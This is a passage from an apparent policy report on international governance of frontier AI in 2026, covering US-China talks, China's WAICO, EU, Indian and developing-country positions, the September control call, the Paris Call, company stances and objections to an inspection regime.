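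The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave one example, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The principle is useful, but it would not limit the training of frontier models, and neither government could easily check whether the other was following it.

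The US administration has been willing to negotiate with China despite its fear of authoritarian influence, so its main objection seems to be to bodies in which other countries could outvote it or shape the rules without its consent. In a bilateral deal, each government can refuse any term. An agreement led by the two powers, with the UN in a supporting role, therefore looks more acceptable to Washington than a UN agency, although nothing announced so far includes inspections.

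### China supports the UN and has founded its own organisation

China voted for the Panel and usually presents the UN as the right place to discuss AI, but it has also created an alternative. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China had proposed the organisation a year earlier.

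*World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that twelve of the founders are in Asia and ten in Africa. These include Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia. Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Serbia also signed. The United States is not a member, and press reports name no EU country. The organisation therefore has many poorer countries among its members, but few members other than China have advanced AI companies.

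WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Its agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter and to AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". However, China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as part of a push to shape technology governance outside the UN system. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023.

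Xi said WAICO answered a call from the Global South. At the same conference, he promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years. About 1,000 places a year is modest for so many countries, but the offer is definite, while the UN is still looking for donors to its Global Fund for AI.

Xinhua's reports of WAICO's launch mention no budget, no formula for dues and no number of ratifications needed for the agreement to take effect. If China paid most of the costs, it would probably have strong influence over the organisation's work, as large donors do elsewhere. There is no sign that WAICO could inspect laboratories or limit training runs, in China or anywhere else.

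WAICO may still affect the chances of a wider agreement. It could give China a way to bring many developing countries into such an agreement, or it could produce standards that compete with those of the G7. Its members do not seem to think that joining it rules out other arrangements. Kazakhstan's president praised WAICO at its launch in July and two months later signed a call, led by Western governments, for UN members to consider a new AI institution.

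China itself did not sign that call. Xi's support for safety coordination is encouraging, but a general willingness to discuss risks is a much smaller commitment than letting foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres.

### The EU, India and the developing countries' bloc

The EU has gone furthest in imposing legal duties on AI developers. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks when a general-purpose model meets the law's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in training. This resembles the international reporting duty discussed in the section on legal texts, except that it depends on access to the European market, so a laboratory that kept a model for internal use abroad could fall outside it.

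European governments also have less to lose from strict limits, because most frontier laboratories are American or Chinese. Their support may reflect this as well as a stronger belief in regulation. Their commitment to a new institution varies. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen signed the September call for UN members to explore one, but only eight of the EU's 27 national governments were on the original list of signatories.

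India was not on that list and did not sign the Paris Call in November. Both documents remained open to new signatures, so its absence is weak evidence of opposition. Its earlier objections to a resolution on autonomous weapons and to lawmaking by the Security Council are more informative. Its national AI guidelines of November 2025 rely mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures.

India also wants a permanent seat on the Security Council. At the August 2025 meeting, Japan's delegate, speaking also for India, Brazil and Germany, demanded urgent reform of the Council. India would probably find it hard to accept AI rules from a body in which China had a veto and India did not. It might be more open to a treaty that made it one of the leading members from the start.

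The Group of 77 and China wants access to AI and a vote on the rules. After the August resolution passed, the bloc said its flexibility in the negotiations did not mean it had given up on capacity-building or meaningful participation. In February 2026 it called for "comprehensive international frameworks" that include developing countries fairly. The bloc is asking for more international governance, though not necessarily for a cap on training runs.

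Richer countries could provide access to AI without giving poorer ones a vote, but the arrangement would look like a club that rations technology. If every country had an equal vote, states with no frontier laboratories could outvote the two countries that have most of them. One compromise is a double majority. The Global Environment Facility can require approval from both 60% of its participants and donors representing 60% of contributions. An AI agency could require a majority of members and, separately, a majority weighted by compute. It would still need a rule to stop a country with most of the world's compute from deciding the second vote alone.

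### From the September call to the Paris Call

The clearest request for a new institution came on 21 September 2026, when leaders and ministers from 20 countries, together with von der Leyen, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries the next day.

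The signatories wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before releasing a model, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems crossed capability thresholds.

The call comes much closer to an AI control regime than resolution 79/325 does. But the word "explore" leaves the signatories free to decide against an institution, and convening states after a system has crossed a threshold is different from stopping its development. The call also names no budget or penalties. It shows that a varied group of governments will discuss verification, and the next test is whether they will let inspectors into their own data centres.

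President Emmanuel Macron hosted the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security seven weeks later, on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society organisations. A list published the next day in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one of the ten companies, the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

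Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Bessent took part in the discussions.

The signatories agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive findings. Developers promised to disclose known risks and to build ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers. The shutdown promise is the most relevant to an AI control regime, since a company cannot comply with a government order to pause unless it has the technical means to do so.

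The declaration contains no shared risk limits, no inspectors and no penalties. It leaves safety standards to national authorities, and developers need only support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The French group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth. The Dutch government's version and the Élysée's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), mention an urgent need for results on verification, but the Canadian version omits the word "verification".

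The governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both texts. In September they had asked UN members to explore an institution that could enable verification. In Paris they agreed only to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" for sharing information about incidents would help. They may not have changed their minds, but may have accepted weaker language to bring companies and other governments on board. The difference between the texts suggests how quickly binding powers can disappear when more parties have to agree.

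### What AI companies will support

OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the White House accord and the Paris Call, while Google and Meta signed only the accord. Both documents support outside checks, but neither calls for an international body with binding powers. The Paris Call instead advocates a clear and predictable regulatory framework, led by national authorities, that gives companies legal certainty.

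Some company leaders have gone further on their own. In 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need an international authority for superintelligence, similar to the IAEA, that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment above a certain threshold. In 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested combining a research centre like CERN with a monitoring body like the IAEA.

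These statements show that some people inside the leading laboratories are willing to consider an inspectorate. But they are much weaker than a company's agreement to let inspectors examine an unreleased model, and neither Altman nor Hassabis set out a treaty that would bind his company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a slowdown in AI development, but he said at the White House in September that the mechanism for dealing with the risks was "still under discussion".

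A company can have selfish reasons to support regulation, because a large laboratory can afford costly audits more easily than a small competitor can. It may also sincerely want to slow down but fear that rivals will not. A common limit would help with that problem, so governments have good reason to ask each company which inspections it would accept if its competitors had to accept them too.

### Objections of principle

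In February the United States cited sovereignty, an objection of principle that would apply even if a country had no AI industry to protect. Governments answer to their own citizens, and many people think national governments should keep control of decisions about such an important technology. The best reply is that a treaty binds a state only with its consent, and that countries without frontier laboratories already have little control, as the US order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed. An agreement could give other governments some say in such decisions.

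That reply does not work for a Security Council rule, which would bind states that had never consented to it. The sovereignty objection is therefore stronger from a small country than from the United States or China, which could veto the rule.

Voters cannot remove an international official who makes a bad decision, and they have no more control over the private auditors in the White House accord. To make international officials more accountable, national parliaments could approve the treaty and its budget, and a tribunal could hear appeals against the inspectors. If experts must revise compute thresholds every few months, parliaments cannot approve each change, but they could set limits within which the experts may act.

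Governments also fear capture, though they disagree about by whom. The United States worries about authoritarian states, while Oweke, the former negotiator writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports wide agreement among governments that the Panel needed protection from large technology companies. An agency could limit staff from any one country or employer, publish conflicts of interest and use rules that leave little room for judgement, such as chip counts. These safeguards would not remove all political pressure, but a government that stays away gives more influence to the states it distrusts, which is a problem for the US approach to the Panel.

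### Objections of interest

The most important objection based on national interest is that limits would make a country lose its lead or stop it from catching up. A reasonable reply to Washington is that a race may not protect its lead for long, since the nearest Chinese company is estimated to be only about six months behind. A cap that both sides obeyed might preserve the gap, but that gives China a reason to refuse, because it would be agreeing to stay behind.

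China would probably need something in return, such as access to advanced chips or to the benefits of American models. The United States would then have to give up part of its advantage. A deal would be much easier if both governments feared losing control of AI more than they feared each other. Their talks on superintelligence suggest some shared concern, but the new US chip restrictions show that the rivalry continues.

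Secrecy is both a practical and a political objection to inspections, since inspectors might expose military plans or valuable company research. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier AI development in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. Inspectors could begin with chip records and sealed equipment, which reveal less than a model's code. This addresses the objection better for commercial laboratories than for military ones, because a government may refuse to confirm that a military facility exists. A regime that ignored such facilities would leave a large loophole.

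Governments may also object to the cost. The agency itself would be cheap for a large economy, but the country might also give up growth, which would be a larger cost. Rugaber and colleagues note that spending on data centres has already lifted the US economy and stock market, and Trump praised AI executives for producing "unbelievable growth". A cap on only the largest new training runs would let businesses keep using existing models, so much of the economic benefit could continue. Investors who had paid for data centres because they expected much more capable models would still lose money, so they would have good reason to lobby against the cap.
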